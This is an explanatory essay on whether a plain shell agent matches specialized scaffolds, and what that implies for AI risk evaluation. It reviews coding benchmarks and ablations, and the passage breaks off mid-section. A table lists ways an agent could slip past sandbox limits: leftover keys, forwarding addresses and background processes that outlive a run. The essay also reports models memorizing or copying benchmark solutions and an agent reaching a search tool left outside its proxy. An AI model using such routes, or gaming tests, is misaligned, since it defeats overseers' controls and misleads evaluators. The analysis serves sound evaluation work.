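# Does general shell access make specialized agent scaffolding irrelevant to AI risk?

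## The terms of the question and the argument behind it

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software that lets the model act. The model produces only text. The software, called a scaffold or harness, sends the model instructions, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results, repeating this until the task ends. Scaffolds range from about a hundred lines of code to commercial products with dozens of tools, helper agents and memory that lasts between sessions.

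People who work on AI safety disagree about how much scaffolding matters. An evaluator testing whether a model could break into a company's network has to pick a scaffold, and an engineer trying to stop an agent from doing damage has to decide which parts of the system to guard. One view is that a model able to type any command into a computer already has everything a purpose-built scaffold could give it, so the evaluator and the engineer can consider only the model. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) argues roughly the opposite, that the scaffold, not the model, determines what an agent can perceive and how it acts.

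### The agent loop and the shell

A language model reads and writes tokens, chunks of text that are on average a little shorter than an English word. On its own, it takes in a text, writes a continuation and stops. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) does not count such a model as an agent, because it has no memory that carries its state between calls and no tools to act with. The most basic scaffold is a loop that supplies both.

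Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a small shop program whose tests fail. The scaffold sends the model some general instructions, a description of the one available tool, and the request. The model answers with a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names the tool and gives its input, here the command `pytest` to run the program's tests. The tool call has no effect until the scaffold executes the command. The scaffold then captures the output, which shows that a basket came to 11 where the test expected 12, adds it to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model writes `cat basket.py` to read the file, finds a line that skips the last item, writes a command that corrects the line, and calls `pytest` again. The tests pass, the model writes a closing message that contains no tool call, and the scaffold stops. Anthropic's documentation for its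 coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, breaks a request to fix failing tests into much the same steps.

The tool in this run was a shell, the program that reads typed commands and gets the operating system to carry them out. Shell access means the ability to run any command on a computer, within the permissions of the account and the machine. An account without administrator rights may be unable to open other users' files, and a machine without a network connection cannot download anything. Evaluators often restrict access further with a sandbox, an isolated computer or container. Within those limits, a shell still differs in kind from most tools because its commands can write and run new programs. Unlike a file-search tool, which only searches files, a shell lets a model write its own search program, then a program to sort the results, then one to send them somewhere.

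### What a scaffold contains

*What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) gives four necessary conditions for a harness: a loop, an interface to tools, active management of what enters and leaves the model's context window (the limited amount of text it can take in at once), and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. Helper agents are optional. Read strictly, the third condition excludes the plainest loops, which append every output to the conversation and never trim it. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, counts these loops as the smallest form of scaffold. This broader usage suits the question better because people compare elaborate scaffolds with the plain loop. Some authors also reserve "scaffold" for the parts that developers assemble before a run and "harness" for the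 software that runs them, but one term is enough here because *Harness Engineering* treats the two as near-synonyms.

They found a wide range. The examples in the last column come from Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and the open-source system OpenHands.

| Part | What it does | Smallest form | An elaborate form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control flow | Alternates model calls with actions and handles failures | One loop around one tool | OpenHands: batches of parallel actions over a stored log of events |
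| Tools | Define what the model can request | A shell | Claude Code: 43 separate tools |
| Context management | Settles which text the model receives | The full history | Codex: notes that agents maintain across sessions |
| Helper agents | Take over parts of the task | None | Claude Code: helpers that can start further helpers |
| Limits and permissions | Stop the run, or block an action | A cap on cost and on steps | Codex: written rules, a second model that reviews requests, isolation by the operating system |

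In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues add some easily overlooked items, including prewritten guidance documents, voting among several attempts, and limits on tokens, time and cost. Such limits matter because a scaffold that stops the model after fifty steps will fail every task that needs sixty, however good the model is.

A plain shell agent, which is a model in a simple loop whose only tool is a shell, is near the bottom of each row. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, uses one called mini-SWE-agent as its standard setting for comparing models.

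### General and specialized scaffolds

A general scaffold stays the same across tasks, while a specialized scaffold is designed for one kind of task or one benchmark, with its own tools, roles or fixed procedures. OpAgent, an example in *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, is specialized for navigating websites. It splits that work among a planner, a component that locates items on the page, a critic and a summarizer.

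Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, points out that an agent may depend heavily on its scaffold even if the scaffold isn't specific to any environment. Claude Code, for example, summarizes long conversations, starts helper agents and checks permissions, yet Anthropic presents it as useful for anything a person can do from the command line, from writing documents to researching a topic. Its scaffold is elaborate, but general by the definition above.

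METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, calls Claude Code and Codex "specialized scaffolds" in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) because their makers optimized each for their own family of models. It classifies its own scaffold, Triframe, as general, even though Triframe has several helpers propose and rate possible actions before every step. So "specialized" can mean fitted to a task or fitted to a model, and a result about one may not apply to the other. Gundlach and colleagues warn that even many of the benchmark-specific scaffolds in their data are "quite general in their design and affordances".

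Penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, raises a different difficulty, which is whether the attack tools count as part of the scaffold or part of the environment. When a plain loop runs on a machine stocked with network scanners and password crackers, the scaffold is still simple and the specialization lies in the environment. Rodionov draws the line in the same place, counting helper programs that come with a task as part of the task's description. The choice affects how one reads an experiment in which removing the programs lowers the success rate. The drop is evidence that scaffolds matter if the programs belong to the scaffold, but if they belong to the environment, it shows that a well-stocked machine beats a bare one. If the model can download the programs itself, removing them may hardly lower the success rate.

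### Elicitation

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, using prompts, tools, scaffolds and budgets. Evaluators need it because, as Starace (2026) argues in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, published scores reflect both a model's capability and the limits of its scaffold. The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and the score the same model reaches with better elicitation. The gap can be large. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a set of software problems with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort.

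A measured score is therefore a lower bound on ability. According to the claim about shells, one source of the gap between score and ability no longer exists, because special tools, roles and procedures add nothing further once a model has a shell and a fair budget.

### What "risk" can refer to

The word covers several things here, and they can move independently.

One measure of AI risk is the most that a malicious user with patience, money and skill could achieve with the model. Such a user can build or borrow whatever scaffold works best, so this measure is an upper limit.

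Risk also depends on how much money and effort an attack takes. Most people who might want to carry out an attack couldn't if it took an expert a month to set up and $10,000 in model fees, but most could if it took $250 and one typed sentence. Scaffolds with equal success rates can differ by about that much in cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared scaffolds on programming tasks and found that, for the same model, pass rates were within 8 percentage points of each other, while the tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

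An agent can also do harm that nobody asked for. For example, a user tells it to free some disk space and it deletes the only copy of a backup. No attacker is involved, and the agent's skill at the task is not really the issue. Whether such a command runs depends partly on the scaffold. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user has to approve each shell command before it runs, while in auto mode a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the ones it rates as risky. These checks help a careful user a good deal but don't restrict an attacker who runs the model in their own scaffold.

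### The argument in three premises

The case for ignoring scaffolds can be set out like this:

1. Whatever a specialized scaffold lets a model do, a shell lets it do too.
2. Current models do make that use of a shell, so their performance is the same with or without the specialized scaffold.
3. Risk depends only on that performance.

Therefore the scaffold makes no difference to risk.

The conclusion follows from the second and third premises alone. The first premise gives a reason to expect the second to hold on untested tasks, and the argument relies mostly on that reason when the tasks are dangerous.

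*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) defends something close to premises 1 and 2 for office software. It argues that an agent with only a terminal and a file system can do many business tasks at least as well as agents with more machinery, provided the software has a stable API, an interface that lets other programs operate it. In one run, the task was to order an iPad Pro from a company catalog. An agent with a fixed set of tools found the item but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket instead. An agent that used a web browser got lost in the page's embedded frames. The terminal agent formatted its request badly and tried addresses that did not exist, but it recovered from both errors and placed the order at about a tenth of the browser agent's cost. The paper does not address danger, so premise 3 needs other support.

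Premise 1 is about which actions an agent can take, so refuting it would require an action that a specialized scaffold makes possible and that no command on the same machine can reproduce. Given the condition about APIs, likely candidates are a function that exists only as a button on a screen, or a tool that uses a password stored where the agent's account cannot read it. Bechard and colleagues themselves test browser access as a fallback for tasks that require a graphical interface.

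Premise 2 concerns what models do with the reach they have, and Rodionov stresses that having tools can be very different from using them well. An ablation that swaps the scaffold but keeps the model, tasks and token budget fixed could refute the premise. If the specialized scaffold reliably performs better, the premise is false for that model and that kind of task. Changing only the scaffold is difficult, however. Starace set out to give three scaffolds identical tools, but the simplest kept a different web tool from the other two, so comparisons with it mix the effects of the control flow and the tool.

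The word "current" also means that the truth of premise 2 can change as models change. Rodionov takes seriously the hypothesis that stronger models will increasingly build for themselves the procedures that developers now supply. Gundlach and colleagues consider a similar possibility but think it less likely than scaffolds staying as important or becoming more so. Either way, refuting the premise with last year's models would not settle whether it holds for this year's.

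Two agents that complete the same tasks equally often but differ in risk would be evidence against premise 3. How easy such a pair is to find depends on the kind of risk. For the ceiling on misuse, the premise is close to true by definition, as long as "performance" means performance on harmful tasks. For the cost of misuse, a fortyfold difference in tokens would count against the premise if something similar held for attacks. For unasked harm, one could compare the same model with and without an approval step and check whether the damage changed while the success rate did not.

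### What "no difference" could mean

Even the conclusion can be read in more than one way. Let p(m, s, t) be the probability that model m with scaffold s completes task t, and let s₀ be the plain loop with a shell. One reading is that a specialized scaffold s makes no difference on average, meaning that p(m, s, t) − p(m, s₀, t) averages about zero over models and tasks. Another is that scaffolds make no difference to the best achievable result, meaning that for each model and task, the maximum of p(m, s, t) over all available scaffolds is about p(m, s₀, t).

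The first can hold while the second fails, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gives a clear example, though it used question-answering tests of safety, not agents with shells. Across 60,112 scored answers from six models, the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. One scaffold split each question into parts for separate model calls and then merged the answers. On the same test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

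Failing to find a difference is also not enough to show that scaffolding matters little on average. METR found no statistically significant gap between its own scaffolds and the two commercial products, but there could still be a modest gap in either direction. Gringras set a margin of 2 points in advance and tested whether the pooled effect fell within it. Two of the three scaffolds passed, which is positive evidence of near-equality, but only for the pooled average.

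To find a model's maximum capability, Gundlach and colleagues recommend trying several scaffolds and taking the best result. To predict how it will perform in ordinary use, they recommend testing it only with the scaffold people will actually use.

"The scaffold need not be examined" is a claim about what evaluators and engineers should do, and it needs the most support of the three. It holds only if the difference the scaffold makes stays small for future models and for harmful tasks that testers seldom run, and if the burden of checking outweighs the harm from an occasional wrong guess. Even if the other two claims are true, this one could be false if the scaffold contains the approval step. Gringras finds that the scaffold accounts for half a percent of the variation on average, but still concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

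## What a shell can and cannot replace

Premise 1, that a shell can replace a specialized scaffold, is true of the parts that are programs or stored text, because a model with a shell can write those itself. Other parts, such as the spending limit on a run, are outside the machine that executes the commands.

### Tools

Custom tools are the easiest part of a scaffold to replace, because they are programs and a shell can run them. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, sorts most of their tools into reading, searching, editing and executing. The single shell tool in mini-SWE-agent can do all four.

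*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of having agents act by writing code. Most agents then requested one tool call at a time, in plain text or structured JSON. The paper's method, CodeAct, had the model write a Python program instead, so a single action could call several tools, loop over a list and pass one tool's output to the next. On 82 tasks that needed several tools, GPT-4 solved 74.4% with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and it needed about two fewer turns per task with code. Code was the best format, or tied for best, for 12 of the 17 models. Weak models gained little, and no open model solved more than 16% in any format.

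Those 82 tasks came with handmade tools for the programs to call, so the comparison shows the advantage of combining tools freely, but not that a model can make them. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested that in *Live-SWE-agent*, using an agent that starts as mini-SWE-agent. In the prompt, they invite the model to write scripts that help with the problem at hand, and after every command the scaffold adds a message asking whether a new tool would be useful. One script the model wrote replaces text in a file and prints a warning if the text is missing, whereas the standard command `sed` reports success even when it has changed nothing. Another displays library catalog records stored in MARC, a specialized format.

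With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Live-SWE-agent solved 75.4% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70.6% for mini-SWE-agent. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, it solved 45.8%, compared with 43.6% for SWE-agent, which has handmade viewing and editing tools and close to 7,000 lines of code. That lead is about 16 problems out of 731, and Xia and colleagues took SWE-agent's score from earlier reports instead of rerunning it. It is therefore safer to conclude that the tools Live-SWE-agent wrote for itself were about as good as the handmade ones.

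More recent models seem to need handmade tools even less. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 simulated office work, once with only a catalog of job-specific tools and once with only a shell. With the shell, the models scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher on tasks in a simulated software company, and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on tasks from banking, consulting and law. Adding the catalog to the shell brought no detectable gain. The researchers had to build the software company's catalog themselves, and a better one might have narrowed the larger gap, but it would have had to be much better to close it.

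### Memory, procedures and helpers

An agent with shell access can use ordinary files as its memory. In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that operates websites and desktop programs entirely through terminal commands. It keeps notes, extracted values and records of failures in files instead of a separate memory system. When they told GPT-5.6 Sol not to use commands to change files, its average score on desktop tasks fell from 67.9% to 55.5%. The ban also covered the documents that the tasks were about, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the loss of memory.

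Saving output to files does not free up space in the context window, because no command on the machine removes anything from the conversation that the scaffold sends to the model. A careful agent can send long output to a file and read only the lines it needs, but the conversation still grows. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often runs overflowed the window, using four models on SWE-bench Verified. When the scaffold never trimmed the conversation, 78.7% of runs ended by overflowing a 32,000-token window, compared with 8.7% for a 128,000-token window. No runs overflowed with any of the four trimming or summarizing methods tested. A shell therefore can't replace the scaffold's trimming and summarizing, though these matter less as windows get longer.

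A model with shell access can write a fixed procedure as a script, such as one that runs the tests, checks the formatting and packages the result in the same order every time. If a step needs judgment, the script has to call a model or hand control back to the agent. The script also runs only when the model calls it, whereas a scaffold runs its built-in procedures automatically.

Helper agents are further runs of a model, so a shell can start them only if the machine has access to a model. That requires either a network connection and a valid key, or a copy of the model's weights and the hardware to run it. A helper can then be a shell command, and Lu and colleagues installed a planner and a checker this way. With these helpers, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 67.9% to 67.3% and GPT-5.5's from 63.2% to 60.4%, while the median number of turns rose by about half for one model and nearly doubled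 for the other. The planner often set the wrong criteria for success, and both models already checked their own work, so an agent without helpers loses little on tasks like these.

### What no command can supply

Besides programs and files, an agent may lack things such as more steps, a larger budget or access to a server. Live-SWE-agent stopped after 250 steps or $3 per problem, and nothing the model typed could raise those limits. Lu and colleagues left out two desktop tasks because the GitLab server those tasks needed was not available.

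| What is missing | What controls it | When an agent with a shell might still get it |
|---|---|---|
| More tokens | A counter in the scaffold or at the model's provider | The machine can reach another model outside that count |
| Another attempt after the run ends | The program that starts and stops runs | A background process survives the run and can call a model |
| A password or key | Another account or machine | Someone left a copy in a file the agent can read |
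| A network connection | A firewall or proxy outside the machine | An address on the permitted list forwards requests |
| Physical access | Whoever is in the room | A connected device accepts commands |

The last column describes mistakes or oversights in the setup more than powers of the shell. Without one of them, the agent is stuck.

A scaffold can also have a connection that the shell lacks. Rodionov ran an agent in a container whose proxy passed traffic only to the model service, and switched off the agent's normal web search. A second search tool outside the container was accidentally left available, and the agent tried to use it in 15 of 8,424 task runs. Commands in the container had no such route to the web. So premise 1 is false if it covers every possible scaffold. It is close to true if the two scaffolds have the same permissions, connections, token budget and context management,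 and if the shell can start a model wherever the specialized scaffold does. Under those conditions the scaffolds can still differ in their tools and written procedures, which are most of what people mean by a specialized scaffold.

### Being able to do something and reliably doing it

Suppose two copies of one model, running on identical machines with the same permissions and token budget, each have to repair a program and submit the change. One copy's instructions include a short checklist: reproduce the fault, fix it, run all the tests, and make sure the change isn't empty. The other copy has no checklist, although it could write one in a few seconds. Both copies can take the same actions, so they are equal under premise 1, but their success rates can still differ.

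Suppose the agent makes a mistake in a fraction e of tasks that a final check would let it catch and correct. Without a checklist, it runs the check with probability q, whether or not it has made the mistake. If the copy with the checklist always runs the check, its success rate is higher by e(1 − q). With e at 10% and q at 80%, the checklist raises the success rate by 2 percentage points. A better model can shrink this difference by making fewer mistakes or remembering the check more often, but a shell changes neither rate. The chance of an omission also grows with the number of steps in a task. If omissions are independent, an agent that remembers each necessary step 95% of the time remembers all ten steps of a ten-step task only about 60% of the time.

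*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang et al., 2026) describes real cases of this kind. Agents working on SWE-bench often saved their changes to the project's history before submitting, which left the evaluator with an empty patch. A rule to inspect the pending changes before finishing raised the pass rate by more than 2%. In data-analysis tasks, agents often measured a model's accuracy on its own training data, even though the underlying language model could set up a test on separate data.

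Live-SWE-agent shows the same thing with tools. On a sample of 50 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% with the plain shell, 64% when told in the prompt that it could write tools, and 76% when also asked after each step whether a tool would help. The last gain is only six problems. On the full 500, both additions together gained 4.8 points, which is probably the better estimate. The shell was identical in each version, and only a few sentences of prompting changed. Those sentences are part of a scaffold, so the result supports premise 1 but counts against premise 2, at least for Sonnet 4.5. The much weaker GPT-5 Nano fell from 44% to 14% with the same prompting, because it misunderstood the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop.

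Some models do much worse when the shell is their only tool. When Fan and colleagues removed the ready-made file and search tools, the smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, dropped from 25.2% to 10.2% on SWE-bench Verified. On a set of command-line tasks, about two thirds of its shell-only runs ended after it called tools that didn't exist. Mistral Medium 3.5 dropped from 68.6% to 45.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and about a third of its shell-only runs ended without editing a file. But the largest Nemotron, with 550 billion parameters, improved from 65.8% to 69.4% and cost less than half as much.

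Strong models also write tools readily. GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one script in 84.8% of Lu and colleagues' desktop tasks, though it reused only about a quarter of the 776 scripts it wrote. If the main effect of the reminder in Live-SWE-agent was to get the model to write scripts, the reminder is less useful for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol.

The thought experiment assumes that the agent could have written an equally good checklist. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) came close to testing this. It used "skills", which are folders of written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts and reference material. Three commercial agents attempted 87 tasks without skills, with skills prepared by people, and with skills the agent had to write before starting. Compared with no skills, the prepared skills raised pass rates by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while the self-written ones lowered them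 by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Li and colleagues examined the runs and found that some agents never opened the skills they had written, that the writing used up effort needed for the task, and that some skills contained confidently stated errors.

The prepared skills contained specialist knowledge, some of which the models may have lacked, so the result doesn't show that a checklist of familiar steps is worth 20 points. A shell doesn't help an agent write down what it doesn't know. Li and colleagues also made the agents write skills for every task, whereas an agent left to itself might write them only when it saw a use for them.

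Other results are less discouraging. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that model-written skills often did better than handcrafted ones. In *SkillEvolBench* (2026), agents wrote their own skills. When they revised those skills only after failures, scores fell by 2.56 points on average and eight of ten models did worse, but when they updated the skills constantly, scores rose by 0.44 points. Mak and colleagues encouraged agents to build a library of their own tools from task to task and found no detectable gain over the plain shell. Together, these studies give little reason to expect that an agent will close a gap in procedure just because it has somewhere to write the procedure down.

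### One agent in three environments

Rodionov's experiments come closest to isolating procedure from information and tools. The agent is Codex with a shell, a workspace and a small script that starts it and prompts it to continue if it stops early. Rodionov kept the agent's code and prompts the same in three environments: ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover; AGI Maze, a set of labyrinths with keys, rivers and pits; and Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks.

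Rodionov first changed a single instruction. He replaced "Continue working until you have completed your task" with an instruction to continue while the agent could proceed confidently, and otherwise to stop and report the problem. No person read the reports. A script replied to them with a reminder of the goal and a suggestion to reread the description of the environment if necessary, and the agent could then carry on in the same conversation.

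On ARC-AGI-3 this raised the average score by 1.37 to 7.29 points, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. The score is higher when a model completes levels in fewer actions, relative to a human reference. In AGI Maze the new instruction did better in seven of eight comparisons, with differences from −0.20 to +5.23 points. That result is useful because Rodionov developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3 and did not use AGI Maze to choose it. On Terminal-Bench the differences were small, from −1.50 to +2.25 points.

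Rodionov then compared this general agent with one specialized for ARC-AGI-3. The specialized agent sorted its observations by level and attempt and had to maintain a written account of how the game worked, while a script restarted failed levels. This setup gave the model no additional rules or solutions. The general agent could have organized its files the same way, as its prompt explicitly allowed. The figures in parentheses in the table show token use in millions, with each new input token counted as a sixth of an output token and each reused input token as a sixtieth.

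| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop and report | Stop and report, scripted resets | Specialized agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 (9.4) | 34.9 (14.2) | 45.9 (42.2) | 53.2 (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 50.5 (16.1) | 52.4 (20.2) | 61.4 (45.5) | 71.1 (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 70.8 (16.3) | 77.3 (16.6) | 84.6 (18.4) | 92.2 (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6 (15.3) | 91.0 (18.0) | 93.3 (18.9) | 97.9 (26.3) |

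The column for scripted resets is closest to the checklist in the thought experiment. Every agent already had instructions in the game description to restart a level after losing it and to avoid restarting otherwise. Rodionov had the script make that decision for the general agent, restarting the level whenever the agent returned after a loss. This one change recovered about 34% to 60% of the specialized agent's lead over the stop-and-report version, even though the agent already knew the rule.

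Some of these results are better supported than others. Most of the averages come from only three runs through the 25 games. With GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort, the gain from the stop-and-report instruction comes from one unusually good run, and the other two fall within the baseline's range. The evidence for the specialized agent's lead is much stronger, because its worst run beat the best stop-and-report run at every setting.

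A more serious difficulty is that, in every row of the table, the agents that scored higher also used more tokens. Rodionov stresses that the experiments do not separate better procedure from more inference, and stopping to describe a problem is itself extra reasoning. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the scripted resets roughly tripled the cost, so extra inference could explain much of the gain. It seems less likely to explain all of the gain for GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh effort, where the resets added 7.3 points with about 11% more tokens. But token use can also rise because an agent is doing well, since an agent that gets further in a game plays more of it. Settling this would require a comparison at equal token budgets.

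Extra experience did not replace procedure either. In another test, the agents played seven tutorial mazes, with the maps visible, before the scored maze. With GPT-5.5, the tutorials lowered both versions of the agent's scores, by as much as 8.5 points. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they helped both versions at xhigh effort and had mixed effects at max.

The specialized agent's lead over the stop-and-report version shrinks from 18.3 points in the top row of the table to 6.9 in the bottom one, partly because the stop-and-report version already scores 91 there, which leaves only 9 points to gain. The specialized agent gained 28% of the points still available in the top row and 76% in the bottom one, so the smaller lead doesn't by itself show that scaffolding matters less as models improve. On these games, premise 2 fails even for the strongest configuration that Rodionov tested, unless the extra tokens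 account for the difference.

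## Software tasks: plain shell agents against elaborate scaffolds

The best evidence for premise 2 comes from software repair. In 2024, a purpose-built interface clearly beat a bare shell. By 2026, most controlled comparisons using strong models found no significant difference in success rates.

### From SWE-agent to a hundred lines

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues argued in *SWE-agent* (2024) that language models need software designed for them, much as programmers need a good code editor. Their agent could use ordinary shell commands and special ones for searching files, viewing 100 lines at a time and replacing a range of lines. GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of 300 SWE-bench tasks with this interface and 11.0% with only a Linux shell.

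The paper's headline gain is larger, at 10.7 points, because it compares SWE-agent, whose prompt included a worked demonstration, with a shell agent that had none and solved 7.3% of tasks. The gap is 7.0 points when both agents have a demonstration and 9.0 when neither does.

The editing command mattered most. Without it, SWE-agent's score fell to 10.3%, about the same as the shell agent's. A model with only standard commands had to rewrite the whole file or use `sed`, which is awkward for multi-line changes, and neither method shows the result. SWE-agent showed the model the changed lines and rejected edits that introduced syntax errors. Even with this help, GPT-4 Turbo made at least one failed edit in 51.7% of its runs on the full benchmark. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance dropped to 57.2% after one failure.

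Some tools lowered performance. With a search tool that displayed matches one at a time, the model scored 12.0%, compared with 15.7% with no search tool, because it tended to page through every match until it ran out of money or context.

In July 2025 the same group released mini-SWE-agent, which runs each command in a fresh process instead of keeping a shell session open. SWE-bench announced that it had scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified "in 100 lines of Python", and SourcePulse's *mini-swe-agent by SWE-agent* names Claude Sonnet 4 as the model. Bloop's *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps* describes an agent that used the same model with a shell and an editing tool that Anthropic had trained it to use. Bloop found that the agent worked best without the company's own custom tools. This more polished agent scored about 6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, but it also had very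 few tools.

### Where bash-only scores stand

Claude Opus 4.5 led SWE-bench's own leaderboard for mini-SWE-agent in February 2026 with 76.8%, according to software developer Simon Willison. By September, Claude Opus 5 had 97.0% on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a separate leaderboard that uses mini-SWE-agent for nearly all its entries. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores are so close to the maximum.

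A plain shell is therefore enough to reach the top of this benchmark. An elaborate scaffold might still have helped, since the scores developers report for their own models suggest that something in their setups did. The table compares six such scores, collected in There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, with Vals AI's results for the same models in mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Developer's own score | mini-SWE-agent | Difference |
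|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.4% | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 78.2% | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 82.0% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 78.8% | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 80.4% | 68.8% | 11.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 74.2% | 6.0 |

The developer's score is higher every time, but the scaffold may account for only part of the difference, because developers also choose the prompts, the reasoning settings and which results to publish. In Vals AI's own tests, models scored higher in mini-SWE-agent than in the developers' commercial products. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. The runs in the commercial products cost half as much or less per task, though, so those agents may have done less work.

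The benchmark has also lost much of its credibility. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, in which engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of published solutions, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

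Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, which leaves 15 of the 500 tasks unsolved, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 or so flawed ones. It may have guessed some of the unstated requirements, but memorization of the published fixes is a likely explanation for many of these passes. Memorization also makes scaffolds look less important than they are, because a good search tool adds little when the model has already memorized the fix. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that scaffolds make no difference on unfamiliar code.

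OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026, when it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have added footnotes about memorization to their own scores, and argues that every published leaderboard should have a record of how its tasks were checked.

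### METR's comparison of scaffolds

Experiments that keep the model fixed and change the scaffold give better evidence than leaderboards. METR ran one on its own suite of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, some of them private. It measured the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the agent's success rates on tasks of different lengths. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

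METR had already measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop, and GPT-5 in Triframe, METR's own scaffold. It then measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. To judge how much the results depended on chance, it used a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what we would expect if the two were equally good. Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5%, so if anything, GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

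METR checked whether the commercial products had run short of tokens. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per attempt, and GPT-5 had 16 million. Because the results for Claude Code were still rising near the limit, METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. METR also read transcripts of tasks on which the commercial products had done much worse than its own scaffolds. It rescored the runs where the scoring program had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks.

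The transcripts showed some habits better suited to a scaffold with a human user. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, although no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once worked through a four-step plan, realized at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks prompts telling the agents not to give up early could help moderately. It also thinks GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex, might do much better in Codex than GPT-5, but it doubts that the time horizon would more than double.

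The Opus 4.5 result is more relevant to premise 2 because it compares a commercial product with a plain loop. The GPT-5 result compares a commercial product with the more elaborate Triframe, so a tie there would not show that a plain loop is enough. In METR's preliminary tests, GPT-5 did better in Triframe than in ReAct, while Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct.

Terminal-Bench's leaderboard suggests there may be a small difference that METR's test could not detect. The Terminal-Bench team ran six models both in their makers' products and in Terminus 2, a simple terminal agent it built. All four Claude and GPT models scored 2.7 to 5.2 points higher in their makers' products. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4 points higher in its maker's product, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 8.1 points lower. Each score has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so some of the leads could be due to chance, but it would be surprising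 if all of them were.

Such comparisons sometimes change the model as well as the scaffold. SWE-rebench, a benchmark built from recent software problems, ranked Claude Code separately from Claude Opus 4.5 in a standard scaffold. Its maintainers suspect that Claude Code's position is partly due to its use of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for some actions.

### Changing only the tools

In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) made a narrower change. They kept Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) as they were and varied the tools the model could use. One version had all the usual tools. Another had a shell and tools for browsing files, but none for editing them. The third had a single tool that ran Python and shell code.

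Each agent attempted 100 SWE-bench tasks and 93 newly written computation tasks, three times with each set of tools. To prevent copying, the researchers deleted the projects' commit histories before each run and added the grading tests only after the agent had finished. The table compares the version with one tool with the cheaper of the other two.

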